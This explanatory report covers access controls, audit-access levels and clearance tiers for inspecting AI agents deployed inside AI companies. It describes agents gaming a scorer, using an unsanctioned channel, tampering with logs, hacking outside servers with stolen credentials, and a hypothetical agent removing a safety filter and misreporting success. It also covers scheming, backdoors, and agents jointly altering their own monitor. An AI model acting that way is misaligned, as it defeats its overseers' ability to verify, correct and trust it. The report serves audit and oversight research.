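# Access controls and audit rights for inspecting internally deployed multi-agent AI systems

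## Internal deployment, multi-agent systems and the people who inspect them

Staff at AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic hand a growing part of their programming and research to AI systems that run inside the company, sometimes on models that no customer can buy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, defines this practice, called internal deployment, as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". An AI system includes a model, which is a trained network stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. It also includes the standing instructions that the company places in front of each request and any databases the model can search, both of which affect what the system can do.

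Access controls are a company's rules for who may see which models, records and files. Audit rights entitle their holder, under a contract or a law, to obtain such material, question staff or publish findings. Both also matter for released products, but outsiders can at least try those out, which they cannot do with an internal system.

### A coding job for four agents

An agent is an AI model that works over many steps by calling tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. At each step the model writes a request, known as a tool call, to do something such as open a file or run a command. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Many models also write reasoning before they act, which researchers call the chain of thought. A transcript is the record of one agent's run. It contains the agent's instructions, its tool calls,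 their results and, where the company keeps it, the reasoning.

Suppose an engineer wants to speed up the program that feeds training data to a new model. She gives the job to a coordinator agent, which splits it up and starts three more agents. A coder rewrites the program. A tester updates the tests, which are small programs that check whether the code still does what it should. An integrator runs the tests and, if they all pass, merges the new code into the company's code base. The agents share a folder with a file for notes.

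These four agents form a multi-agent system, meaning several agents that run at once and can message or otherwise affect one another, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition is necessarily broad, and it covers even two agents on unrelated jobs that happen to write to the same folder. Three helpers is a modest number. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes agents that delegate dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents. OpenAI's measure of agent working time includes both sub-agents and the agents that researchers start themselves, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

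### Why internal use is harder to see

Customers, journalists, academics and competitors probe a released product, and some publish what goes wrong. Only the developer's staff and other AI systems use an internal system, which may also have had less testing. The public learns roughly what a released model can do around the time of its release, but Stix and colleagues found it unclear whether companies assess internal systems in the same way. A company may instead learn what a system can do, and where it fails, by using it.

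Internally deployed systems may have weaker safeguards, partly because safeguards often make a model less capable. Researchers at AI companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. The companies withhold these models from the public for that reason. An internal tool built on such a model can do things that the commercial version would refuse. Companies also have less commercial reason to improve the safety of a system that no customer will see.

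Permissions, however, may be much wider. An internal agent may be able to read, change and run the company's research code. Stix and colleagues argue that, without limits, this access could extend to the agent's own weights, training process or oversight tools, or to those of its successor. The integrator in the coding job needs permission to merge code. If the code base includes the software that monitors the integrator, that permission also lets it change that software.

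Companies also have models that they have not yet released or never will. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Safe Superintelligence says it plans to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, so it would very likely keep every earlier model in-house. Keeping models internal distorts outsiders' view of how fast the field is moving. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace of progress has barely changed, but that this argument fails once unreleased models are included.

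The Apollo primer describes two dangers. The first is loss of control. A "scheming" system, which covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could take over parts of a company's AI research and shape its successors before anybody noticed. The second is that a company, or a few people in it, could accumulate economic and political power without outsiders knowing.

In April 2025 these concerns were mostly conjecture, as the primer acknowledges. It had no public evidence of what internal systems were permitted to do, and the scheming that researchers had observed by then was incompetent and took place in controlled settings. There is now concrete evidence that the effects of internal use can reach outside the company. OpenAI found that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over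 25% of its research and development*. The later evidence on safeguards is partly more reassuring. Anthropic says that it screens every action of the agents on its main internal platform before the action takes effect, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. That is more oversight than the primer feared there would be, though the company is describing its own controls.

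OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update of November 2026, values the median researcher's use of coding agents in October at $2,400 a day at the list prices outside customers pay, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports from the same update that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, and that at peak times two thirds of researchers had four or more agents running at once, which makes the engineer with her four agents an ordinary case.

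Anthropic counted more than a billion decisions by the agents on its main internal platform in August 2026, when roughly 30,000 of them were busy with research and engineering at any given moment. These figures measure volume but don't show what the agents had permission to do, which was the question in the primer.

### Why many agents are harder to inspect than one

Suppose the engineer's old program had a slow step that dropped any record containing personal data. The coder removes the step and incorrectly writes in the notes file that filtering now happens elsewhere. The tester reads the note and deletes the test for the filter. The integrator runs the remaining tests, which all pass, and merges the code. The coordinator collects three reports of success and tells the engineer that the program is faster and passes its tests. The company then trains a model on records that include personal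 data.

| Transcript | What it contains | How it reads alone |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | Removes the filter, leaves a note that filtering happens elsewhere | Harmless, if another agent did move the filter |
| Tester | Reads the note, deletes a test | Routine removal of an obsolete test |
| Integrator | Runs the remaining tests, merges the code | Correct procedure |
| Coordinator | Receives three reports of success, reports to the engineer | Accurate as far as it goes |

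No single transcript shows the fault, so an inspector has to compare the coder's note with the tester's deletion and then establish that no other agent put the filter back somewhere. The note that links the two is in a shared file. If the company stores transcripts but keeps no history of shared files, the inspector may never learn which agent wrote the note or when. Even a complete reconstruction of events doesn't establish the cause. The coder's chain of thought might show that it expected the coordinator to assign the filter to another agent, or that it wrote the note to get the test out of the way. These are very different findings, but the tool calls are identical in both cases.

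The difficulty grows faster than the number of agents because any two agents might have influenced each other. Four agents make six pairs, while 30,000 make about 450 million. In nearly all of those pairs, the agents have nothing to do with each other, but an inspector needs records to identify the exceptions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic says it designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. The part of that monitoring that examines agents' activity after the fact flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a human. These figures describe the monitor's workload but don't show how often it finds a fault spread over several transcripts, like the missing filter.

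### Inspectors and the controls on what they see

The engineer who started the agents is closest to their work and can usually open their transcripts, but she may not have time to read them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools that summarise and monitor the agents' work, so the engineer often sees a summary instead of the full transcripts.

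Safety staff examine many people's agents. They run the monitors, investigate what the monitors flag and test models for dangerous behaviour. Internal auditors have the narrower job of checking whether the company followed its own rules and reporting to its management or board. Stix and colleagues recommend dividing this work further, between an internal team that carries out technical monitoring and a separate board that supervises decisions about internal deployment. All of these people may know where the records are, but they work for the company whose conduct is in question.

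Outside assessors come from other organisations, by invitation or under contract. They have some independence, but they rely on the company for nearly everything they see. Regulators are public bodies that can in principle compel disclosure, if the law that empowers them covers internal use.

Three controls determine what any of these people can see. The first is clearance, a person's standing permission to see a given class of material. Job titles don't reliably indicate clearance. In its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises future outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Ghaffary's report of the same plan describes access comparable to what the company grants its employees. These are equivalent only if every employee can see what a risk team sees, which a company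 that restricts its most sensitive research will not normally allow.

Inspectors depend on logs, which are stored, time-ordered records of what systems and agents did. Even an inspector with the highest clearance in the company cannot read a note that was never logged.

The last control is restriction of source material, in which companies withhold the weights, training data, code, internal documents and raw (unsummarised) chains of thought behind an agent's outputs. In the coding job, an assessor might receive all four transcripts with the reasoning removed. She could then show that the filter disappeared but could not explain why.

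A company can apply one of these controls loosely and another strictly, so saying that an assessor had "full access" means little without specifying which controls that refers to.

### Inspecting and verifying

An inspector can see a great deal of evidence and still be unable to verify a claim, that is, to show that it is true. What evidence they need depends on the claim. One authentic transcript is enough to show that an agent deleted a test. To show that no agent on the platform deleted a test it should have kept, an inspector needs records of all the relevant activity and grounds for believing that nobody altered them. Reassurances about internal agents are usually negative claims like this one.

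An inspector may also be unable to publish the evidence that would convince outsiders. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. The assessment covered the speed of Anthropic's research, not the conduct of its agents, but it illustrates this problem. Over about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and METR interviewed staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they rested on redacted material, but it told readers that they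 "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

The inspection was still worthwhile. METR read both the public and confidential versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August, and concluded that the public version understated how much research was speeding up, which outsiders could not have discovered from that version alone. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained uncertain. Some of the gap in understanding would therefore remain even if the full report were public.

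Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, but outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic cut more than that reason justifies, because the material is secret.

Anthropic says that its future embedded evaluators will "verify safety practices", but some claims will be easier to verify than others. In a passage that Wheatley quotes, the company calls compute, the processing power that goes into AI research, "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An assessor can check the developer's compute figures against the records of chip suppliers and power companies. Messages between agents are harder to check because they are recorded only if the developer's own software logs them.

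## Levels of access and what each lets an inspector conclude

The terms for an inspector's access come mostly from software testing, where a "black-box" tester can only run a program and a "white-box" tester can also read its code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted the terms to AI, and later schemes build on its definitions.

An inspector with black-box access can submit her own inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access also shows her some of the numbers the model computes as it processes text, which include activations (intermediate values inside the network) and the probability of each word or part of a word that could come next. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, all its activations and its gradients, which measure how small changes to an input or a weight would change the output.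 It also lets her fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on examples she chooses. Casper and colleagues add a variant, de facto white-box access, in which she can run any of these analyses but cannot copy the weights, for instance because they never leave the developer's servers.

These levels are cumulative, so a white-box inspector can do everything that a black-box inspector can. Outside-the-box access is separate and covers material about how the company built and uses the system, such as source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests. An inspector can have either kind of access without the other, for example all of the model's weights but none of this material.

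### One word for different materials

An inspector needed the four transcripts and the history of the shared notes file to find the missing filter in the coding job. These records have no obvious place in the definitions above, since they are not model internals and count as "deployment details" only on a broad reading. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, puts such records in a separate level called grey-box. A grey-box investigator has the logs, prompts, tool-call records and settings of the deployed system, but not the model's weights or training data.

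Two inspectors with "grey-box access" may therefore share only the ability to query the system. For example, one could see the coder's activations during a test but not its note about the filter, while the other could read the note but not see any activations.

Papers also define other access levels differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as white-box material, while Casper and colleagues class both as "outside-the-box". *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes trusted outside auditors as typically having grey-box access, and gives reviewing documentation and testing under controlled conditions as examples of their work. An agreement that promises grey-box access therefore guarantees very little unless it lists the material covered. It is clearer to keep "grey-box"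 for partial access to a model's internals, and to call the logs, prompts and tool-call records of deployed agents "deployment records".

### Three schemes that grade different things

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for outside testers who check a model for abilities such as helping with a cyberattack. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time.

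AL1 combines a broad form of black-box access with minimal information. Testers can query versions of the model from different points in its training, including a helpful-only version, read its raw chain of thought and switch off its input and output filters. The company supplies the model's standing instructions, a list of its tools and assertions about the company's own tests. These assertions can be as brief as a yes or no. For example, METR once received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. AL2 adds next-word probabilities, more detail on the company's test methods and fine-tuning on the testers' own data, which Casper and colleagues would class as white-box. AL3 adds full activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data and complete reports of internal tests. Testers get at least 20 business days at AL1 and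 AL2 and longer at AL3. In practice, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Charnock and colleagues designed these levels to specify what "appropriate" access means in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They match AL1 to the Code's "best practice", AL2 to its "state of the art" and AL3 to methods beyond that, but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they knew only what companies had made public. They also argue that more of one element doesn't make up for a lack of another. For example, a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, is very hard to find by querying the model, even with the full training data, and deeper access helps little if the tester has no time to use it. The levels concern what a model could do, and even the transcripts at AL3 come from the company's tests rather than from agents doing real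 work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident auditors can be in a conclusion about a company. Access is one factor, along with time, the auditors' independence and how much they take on trust.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditors query several versions of the system, interview key staff and read a limited amount of internal material. Brundage and colleagues include access to the raw scores behind next-word probabilities in this lowest level, though Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box access. Auditors can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. But they largely take the company's statements at face value and learn little about internal deployments other than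 the audited system.

An AAL-2 (moderate assurance) audit lasts months. Auditors get grey-box access to key systems, review samples of training and testing logs and information on past incidents, and interview staff across several departments. They repeat some of the company's tests and base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. This is enough to expose negligence, selective reporting of results and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine. They still assume that those areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

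AAL-3, high assurance, requires a multi-year engagement, white-box access to all models, detailed logs, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any system, process or decision. Auditors would catch most concealment if the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4, very high assurance, is for readers who suspect that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. It borrows from arms control, with several independently chosen teams, short-notice inspections, physical tests of hardware and tamper-evident logging throughout the company's infrastructure. The remaining risk comes mostly from evasion methods nobody has thought of.

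Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the upper two levels. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-1 was achievable, that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year with some investment, and that the upper two levels would not be achievable before 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in length and material, but its subject was much narrower than the company's safety. The ranking of the levels is based on reasoning and on practice in other industries, and nobody has yet measured how often AI audits at each level reach the wrong conclusion.

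Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three access regimes by what an investigator can collect, preserve and conclude after an incident. In their hypothetical case, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's supplier has white-box access and traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The financial firm has prompts, tool-call records and policy logs. It can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's database doesn't reproduce the behaviour alone, and reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. A regulator who sees only outputs can show a harmful pattern but can't tell whether the model or its inputs caused it. Her confidence is low, partly because the supplier has updated the model by the time she investigates.

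With internal deployment, one company is both the supplier and the firm, and any outsider starts in the regulator's position. Delay makes that position worse because some evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence from the shortest-lived to the longest-lived: the memory of the chips that run the model, the text the model is given at each step, logs, weights and training data. An inspector who arrives a month late can still examine the weights if the company lets her, but she can't see what an agent had read before it acted unless someone logged it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their access regimes idealised because real investigators often have parts of several, and nobody has yet tested the accompanying workflow on a set of real investigations.

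### One claim at every level

Suppose the company in the coding example claims that no agent in the system tried to act outside its permissions last month. Nobody could check this claim as worded. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) calls a claim auditable when it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching a verdict.

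The word "tried" needs replacing first, because records of actions don't reveal intentions. The company could instead claim that between 1 and 30 September, no agent on the internal platform requested an action that version 4 of the permission policy did not allow it to take, whether or not the request succeeded. The company names two records, the transcripts written by the agents' own software and the log of a gateway, a separate program that another team runs and that every tool call is supposed to pass through. Under Zhao's rule, one authenticated breach contradicts the claim. The records support the claim only if they capture every request and every request complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the inspector names the record she lacks.

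| Access | Favourable evidence it could offer | Rival explanation that remains | Material that would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | In trial runs, agents stay within their permissions | Last month they had other instructions, tools and partner agents | Deployment records for the month |
| Grey-box | In a reconstructed situation, the model gives a forbidden request a very low probability | An agent met a situation that nobody has reconstructed | Deployment records showing what each agent met |
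| White-box | A search of the model's internals finds no tendency to exceed permissions | The search missed it, or a breach arose from messages between agents | Records of the messages and of the requests that followed |
| Outside-the-box | Code and settings show what the policy blocked, and the company attests that it found no breach | Agents made requests that the system refused, or the company did not look | The gateway's log of allowed and refused requests |
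| Transcripts | Every recorded request complied | An agent acted by a route that left no transcript | A log that neither the agents nor the team running them writes |
| Transcripts matched with the gateway's log | Every request appears in both and complied | An agent bypassed both, or the company altered both | Evidence that no other route existed, and a copy of the logs held outside the company from the start |

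An inspector with access only to the model, however deep, can't determine whether the claim is true, because that access shows how agents might behave, not how they behaved. Access to settings alone has the same limit. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a firm's configuration allows an agent to email any outside address, but an auditor can't tell from this alone whether the agent sent any improper emails in March. Internal documents can contradict the claim but can't confirm it. For example, an incident report describing a breach would contradict the claim if an authentic record backed it up.

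Zhao proves that the agents' own records also cannot support the claim that the coder made only permitted requests in September. The coder might have made only permitted requests, all listed in its transcript. Or it might have made the same requests and also opened a forbidden file by a route that its software doesn't record. The transcript is identical in both cases, so any rule based only on the transcript must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Digital signatures on the transcript don't help, because the missing request doesn't change the entries that the company signed. The proof assumes that an independent record-keeper, such as the gateway, is accurate and beyond the control of the team under audit. An outsider who distrusts the whole company would not accept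 that assumption about records kept by another team inside it.

This asymmetry between refuting and supporting the claim also affects what an auditor can conclude at each AAL. At AAL-1 she has only test results and the company's word, so she can't decide the claim. At AAL-2 she may find a breach in the incident records, which would refute the claim, but a clean sample would not prove it. If she checks 3,000 randomly chosen requests and finds no breach, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one request in a thousand is a breach. On a platform with a billion requests a month, the same order of magnitude as the decisions Anthropic counted in August, there could still be nearly a million breaches a month. At AAL-3 she could compare all the logs with the policy and support the claim, provided the monitoring misses nothing. At AAL-4 she could test that condition too. A tester at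 AL3, the highest level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, has white-box access but still cannot decide the claim.

Several agents together can also satisfy the claim while defeating its purpose. Suppose the policy bars the coder from changing the monitoring software but lets the integrator merge changes to any part of the code base. The coder writes a change to the monitor into the shared folder, where it may write freely, and the integrator merges it. The policy allowed every request the two agents made, so complete records would support the claim, even though the coder's change reached software it was barred from changing. The policy has to state whether an action one agent takes through another counts as the first agent's own. Zhao leaves responsibility across chains of delegating agents to future work.

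### Which material answers which question

The claim about permissions concerns events, but other claims concern causes, abilities or decisions, and deployment records may not be the right evidence for those.

| Material | What an inspector can learn from it | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | What the model can do, including some abilities or habits that it does not show when asked | What any agent did on a given day |
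| Training data | Where a behaviour may have come from, for example poisoned examples | Whether agents at work ever showed the behaviour |
| Code and system configuration | Which actions were possible and which checks stood in their way | Whether agents took those actions |
| Raw chains of thought | What the model wrote before it acted, such as an expectation that another agent would restore the filter | Whether that text gives the real cause |
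| Internal documents and interviews | What staff knew, decided and were supposed to do | Whether the systems match the description |
| Deployment records | Which actions and messages occurred, in what order | What nobody logged, and often why an agent acted |

Chains of thought call for the most caution. Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how the models reached them. Reasoning written before an act differs from an explanation given afterwards, but the model still produced it, and an inspector needs other evidence before concluding that it shows why the model acted.

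### Whether more access means better verification

Casper and colleagues made the first full case for deeper access. Part of their argument is that black-box testing can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out, because a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try more than a tiny fraction. If researchers understood the computation inside the model, they could have evidence that a failure is absent. They give the example of a model that might flatter users by adjusting to their politics. To show that it doesn't, a black-box tester can only collect examples of it not doing so. If a white-box tester found that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the model won't treat them differently.

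With gradients, a tester can calculate which change to an input is most likely to make the model fail, instead of guessing. Researchers built some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using white-box access to openly available models, then tried them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that a developer trained the model not to show. Outside-the-box material adds a different kind of evidence. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Casper and colleagues conclude that white- and outside-the-box access allow "substantially more scrutiny" than black-box access alone, which is a weaker claim than saying that more access always means better verification.

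Later experiments give reasons to doubt the stronger idea, at least with current tools. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers trained models to have hidden behaviours and had an AI agent look for them with various tools. The most successful were black-box tools that helped the agent question the model in a structured way. In one group of models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but in another they made almost no difference. *Pando* (2026) explains part of the pattern. When a model gave honest explanations of its behaviour, questioning it worked at least as well as every white-box method. A method that uses gradients to trace outputs back to parts of the input became useful when the model gave no explanation or a misleading one.

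An inspector looking for deception is in the second situation, so these results don't mean the inspector can do without the weights. The results also come from behaviours that researchers implanted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that such results can vary with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, whereas an auditor who reads only documents may never observe that system. This is a good reason not to accept paperwork in place of testing. But the paper goes too far in treating black-box results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool, a looser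 filter or different instructions can change a system's behaviour even when the model stays the same. Internal agents get new tools and instructions all the time, so a test result may no longer describe the system a month later.

A larger difficulty is that no single model contains the behaviour of a group of agents. Brundage and colleagues warn that safe components can form an unsafe system, so an auditor who assesses each part correctly can still misjudge the whole. The attack on Hugging Face is a real case of behaviour that depended on a group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, each in a separate closed environment, used a channel that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and agents coordinated over several days to trick the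 program that scored their work. An inspector might have learned from the weights that such a model was inclined to cheat, but not that the channel existed, who used it or what passed through it. Some of the agents also tried to tamper with logs, which were the records that mattered most.

Seeing more of a record does not make it more trustworthy. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) separates how much an auditor sees from whether anyone could have fabricated it, and grades evidence from 0 to 3. An agent's own account scores 0. Logs that the agent can't alter but its provider can score 1. A score of 2 requires that later tampering would be detectable, and a score of 3 requires that nobody could have fabricated the record. An inspector with white-box access and complete ordinary company logs therefore has a great deal of grade 1 evidence. Even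 a grade 3 record may cover only part of what happened.

More material of any kind can only help an inspector who has time to use it. But when she has to choose between kinds, greater depth in one doesn't replace another. A month of gateway logs is more useful than all the weights for checking the claim about permissions, while the weights could well be more useful for finding out whether the coding agent's model has a hidden habit of removing safeguards. Vadlamani and colleagues note that no single actor sees the whole of a complex AI system, and that failures can come from data pipelines or the way parts fit together as well as from the model.

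*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that starts agents and passes work between them) responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across agents. In an internal deployment, that operator is normally the company under inspection.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documentation, which falls outside the scale from black-box to white-box access. It recommends starting with three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. Only alignment is mainly about the model. For the other two areas, access to staff may be as useful as access to files. For example, an assessor can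 ask engineers which routes bypass the gateway, which she could not establish from the weights or the gateway's own log.

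## Clearance inside the company and what insiders can see

An assessor who asks an engineer which routes bypass the gateway will learn only about the routes the engineer knows. Employees of AI companies don't see everything either. Three long-standing security rules govern what each of them can access.

Need-to-know means that people get a piece of information only if their work requires it, however senior they are. Least privilege applies the same idea to actions. Every account, whether a person or a program uses it, should have only the permissions its task requires. For example, an engineer who reads a log to fix a bug should not be able to delete entries from it. A compartment is a body of material, such as everything about one unreleased model, that is closed to anyone not on a named list, even if they have the same general clearance as the people on it.

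### A clearance table for the coding job

A clearance tier is a standard set of rights that a company gives to everyone in a certain kind of job. A full definition is a table of people, materials and permitted actions. The table needs to specify the actions because "access" can mean reading, searching, running, changing, copying or passing on. For example, hundreds of employees might be allowed to run a model that only a handful can copy.

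The table below shows invented rights for five people at the company in the coding job. The materials resemble those that OpenAI has agreed to open to some outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists these as saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff.

| Role | Agents' transcripts and shared files | Gateway log | Code and permission settings | Weights of the unreleased model | Incident reports and decision records |
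|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent engineer | Read those of her own agents | None | Read and change, for her project | Give the model tasks | Read those on her project |
| Safety researcher | Read those the monitor flags | None | Read the monitor's code | Test the model and read its activations | Read incident reports |
| Security analyst | None | Search all of it | Read permission settings | See who has opened or copied them | Read and write security incidents |
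| Internal auditor | Read a sample | Read a sample | Read all | None | Read all |
| Board member | None | None | None | None | Read summaries, order a review |

Every restriction here has a sensible reason. Other teams' transcripts contain their unreleased ideas, so the engineer sees only her own. The analyst needs the log to catch intruders but has no use for the agents' reasoning. The auditor works from samples because she couldn't read everything anyway. Yet none of the five can answer these questions about the missing filter alone:

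| Question | What it takes | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the coder remove the filter? | The coder's reasoning, and tests of whether the model has a habit of removing safeguards | The engineer has the reasoning, and the safety researcher can run the tests |
| Did the coder make requests that its transcript leaves out? | The transcript and the gateway log, matched request by request | The engineer has the transcript and the analyst has the log. The auditor has both only if the run is in her samples |
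| Have other teams' agents removed safeguards in the same way? | Transcripts and shared files from every team | None of the five |

The safety researcher is the best qualified to judge what the coder did, but she will probably never hear of it. She can open only flagged transcripts, and the monitor may flag none of the four because each looks harmless alone.

The five could answer the first two questions by pooling their rights, if the company lets them share what they have. If the engineer's project is a compartment, she may not be allowed to share the coder's reasoning with a researcher who isn't on the list. Even together, they can't answer the third question, because that requires someone with the right to search every team's transcripts. An account with that right would also be very useful to a thief.

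### Why companies restrict their own staff

Stolen weights are the most serious loss because the company can't get them back. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that safeguards built into the model's behaviour don't stop someone from taking the weights, so the company has to restrict who can reach them.

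In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for protecting model weights, ranging from keeping out amateurs to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The third level is the first that protects against insiders and organised cybercriminals. RAND also recommended keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and authorising fewer people to access them. The scale measures only resistance to theft, so a company could move up it while its safety staff saw less of the evidence they need to judge a model's behaviour.

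Trade secrets are harder to guard than model weights. Weights are an enormous file, so a company can watch for large transfers out of its network, but an employee can explain the idea behind a new model design in a few sentences. Companies therefore limit who hears such ideas. Transcripts raise a similar problem when agents have worked on customers' files, since anyone who can read the transcript can also read any customer data in it.

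Tiers also limit the damage any one person can do, whether she is dishonest, careless or the victim of a theft. The danger isn't only theoretical. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest, some weeks earlier, of a man accused of bugging discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms.

Agents are now another reason to keep permissions narrow, because an account with broad rights is dangerous if an agent can get its password. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Companies may also have reason to keep agents from seeing the details of the controls on them. Gomez and colleagues warn that adversaries who understand specific safeguards can design ways around them, and this could apply to a coding agent that has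 read the monitor's code as well as to a human hacker.

### What the restrictions cost

Safety staff may have to judge runs whose records they can't open. In the example, even if somebody told the researcher about the filter, she could test the model but couldn't read the unflagged transcripts. She also couldn't read the code that the integrator changed, because her right to read code covers only the monitor. The integrator can change any part of the code base, so it has wider permissions than the person reviewing its work. She would need someone else to show her what it did.

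One remedy would be to let reviewers read everything that the agent under review could read or change. If these rights were permanent, someone who reviews many teams' agents would soon have access to nearly the whole company, which defeats least privilege. Temporary rights are a better compromise. The researcher could receive read-only access to everything the integrator can read or change during her review, while the system logs what she opens. She would still need to know which run to ask for.

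Safety staff can lack records for reasons other than restricted access. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this second-hand account is accurate, the obstacle was rushed testing, and a higher clearance would not have given those employees any more to look at.

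### What internal auditors should reach

Among insiders, internal auditors have the strongest claim to inspect work across teams. The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards call for unrestricted access to the records, systems, property and people an audit requires. Gomez and colleagues, most of them at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, examine how far an AI company could follow those standards when some of its files would be dangerous if the wrong people obtained them. They sort the information into four types.

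| Type | Examples | Security risk | What the audit loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Low | A sound audit plan, and any serious check on the board's oversight |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, test methods | Moderate | A check on whether the controls are well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Medium to high | A check on whether staff follow the procedures |
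| Technical | Weights, system logs, test results, infrastructure settings | Highest | Assurance about the models, and much of the assurance about the systems around them |

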